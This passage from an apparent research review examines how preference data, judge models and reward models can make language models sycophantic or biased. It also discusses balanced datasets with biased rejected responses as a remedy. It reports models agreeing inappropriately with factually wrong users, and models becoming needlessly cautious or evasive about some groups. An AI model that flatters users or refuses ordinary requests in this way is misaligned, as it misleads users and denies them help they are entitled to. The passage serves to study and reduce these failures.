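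Training with an automated judge can also make a model more sycophantic. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge model that graded responses for values such as supportiveness or social harmony. One rubric rewarded responses that avoided correcting a user who was factually wrong. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy and wrote two rubrics for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. Favouring the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. For values chosen at random, it increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so not every friendly-sounding rubric makes a model more sycophantic.

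A pleasant tone may also mislead a reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data. The model gave higher scores to text with positive sentiment and disagreed with the human label on 26% of HH-RLHF's pairs. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone often increased the disagreement. A model that learns from such scores could become more flattering even if the annotators never rewarded flattery.

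Some sycophancy comes from the prompt rather than the training data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 already-trained models.

There is less evidence about political leaning. Chehbouni et al. and Li et al. both cite Perez et al., who found that models express stronger political views after RLHF, but neither of the two citing teams traces those views to particular pairs.

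### Do explicit negative examples reduce bias?

Some researchers have built preference data in which the rejected response is biased and the chosen one is not. *BiasDPO* (2024) uses such pairs to train a model with DPO. *GenderAlign* (2024) provides roughly 8,000 single-turn examples about gender, covering stereotypes, discriminatory language, sexism at work and in education, and bias against marginalized genders.

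*GenderAlign* reports that its data reduced gender bias more than HH-RLHF did. This is a good argument for targeted data, especially as HH-RLHF is about 20 times larger, but it doesn't show that the biased rejected responses caused the improvement. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the quality of their chosen responses, and many of HH-RLHF's chosen harmlessness responses are harmful or useless. A fairer test would be to train one model on the unbiased responses alone and another on the same responses paired with biased ones.

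It is also unclear whether the benefit carries over to other groups. All four categories concern gender, so a model that does well on them might still stereotype people by religion, race or dialect. Li's test could help answer this, because it has 48 statements for each of its 24 groups. A developer could train on pairs about 23 groups, test the model on the remaining one, and repeat this for each group. The test would also need statements that deny the stereotypes, because otherwise a model could pass by always saying "No".

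Negative examples of stereotypes could make unequal treatment worse. Suppose every training prompt that mentions women has a sexist rejected response and a cautious chosen one. A model can fit this data by becoming cautious whenever someone mentions women, much as GPT-2 became evasive about African Americans. To prevent this, the data would also need ordinary questions about women, with a direct answer chosen and a needless refusal rejected. In the hypothetical example where 800 of the 1,000 prompts that mention Muslims are provocations, adding 2,000 ordinary requests that mention Muslims would cut the share of provocations from 80% to 27%, about the same as in HH-RLHF as a whole. Unlike deleting every prompt that names the group, this would also give the model practice at answering ordinary questions about it.

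Preference data meant to reduce sycophancy needs a similar balance. If every pair contained a false claim by the user, with a correction as the chosen response and agreement as the rejected one, the model could do well by contradicting every user. The dataset also needs pairs in which the user's claim is true, with agreement chosen and a mistaken correction rejected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing preference data by the validity of the user's claims and reweighting it before training. They also cite Wei and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced models' tendency to adopt a user's opinion.
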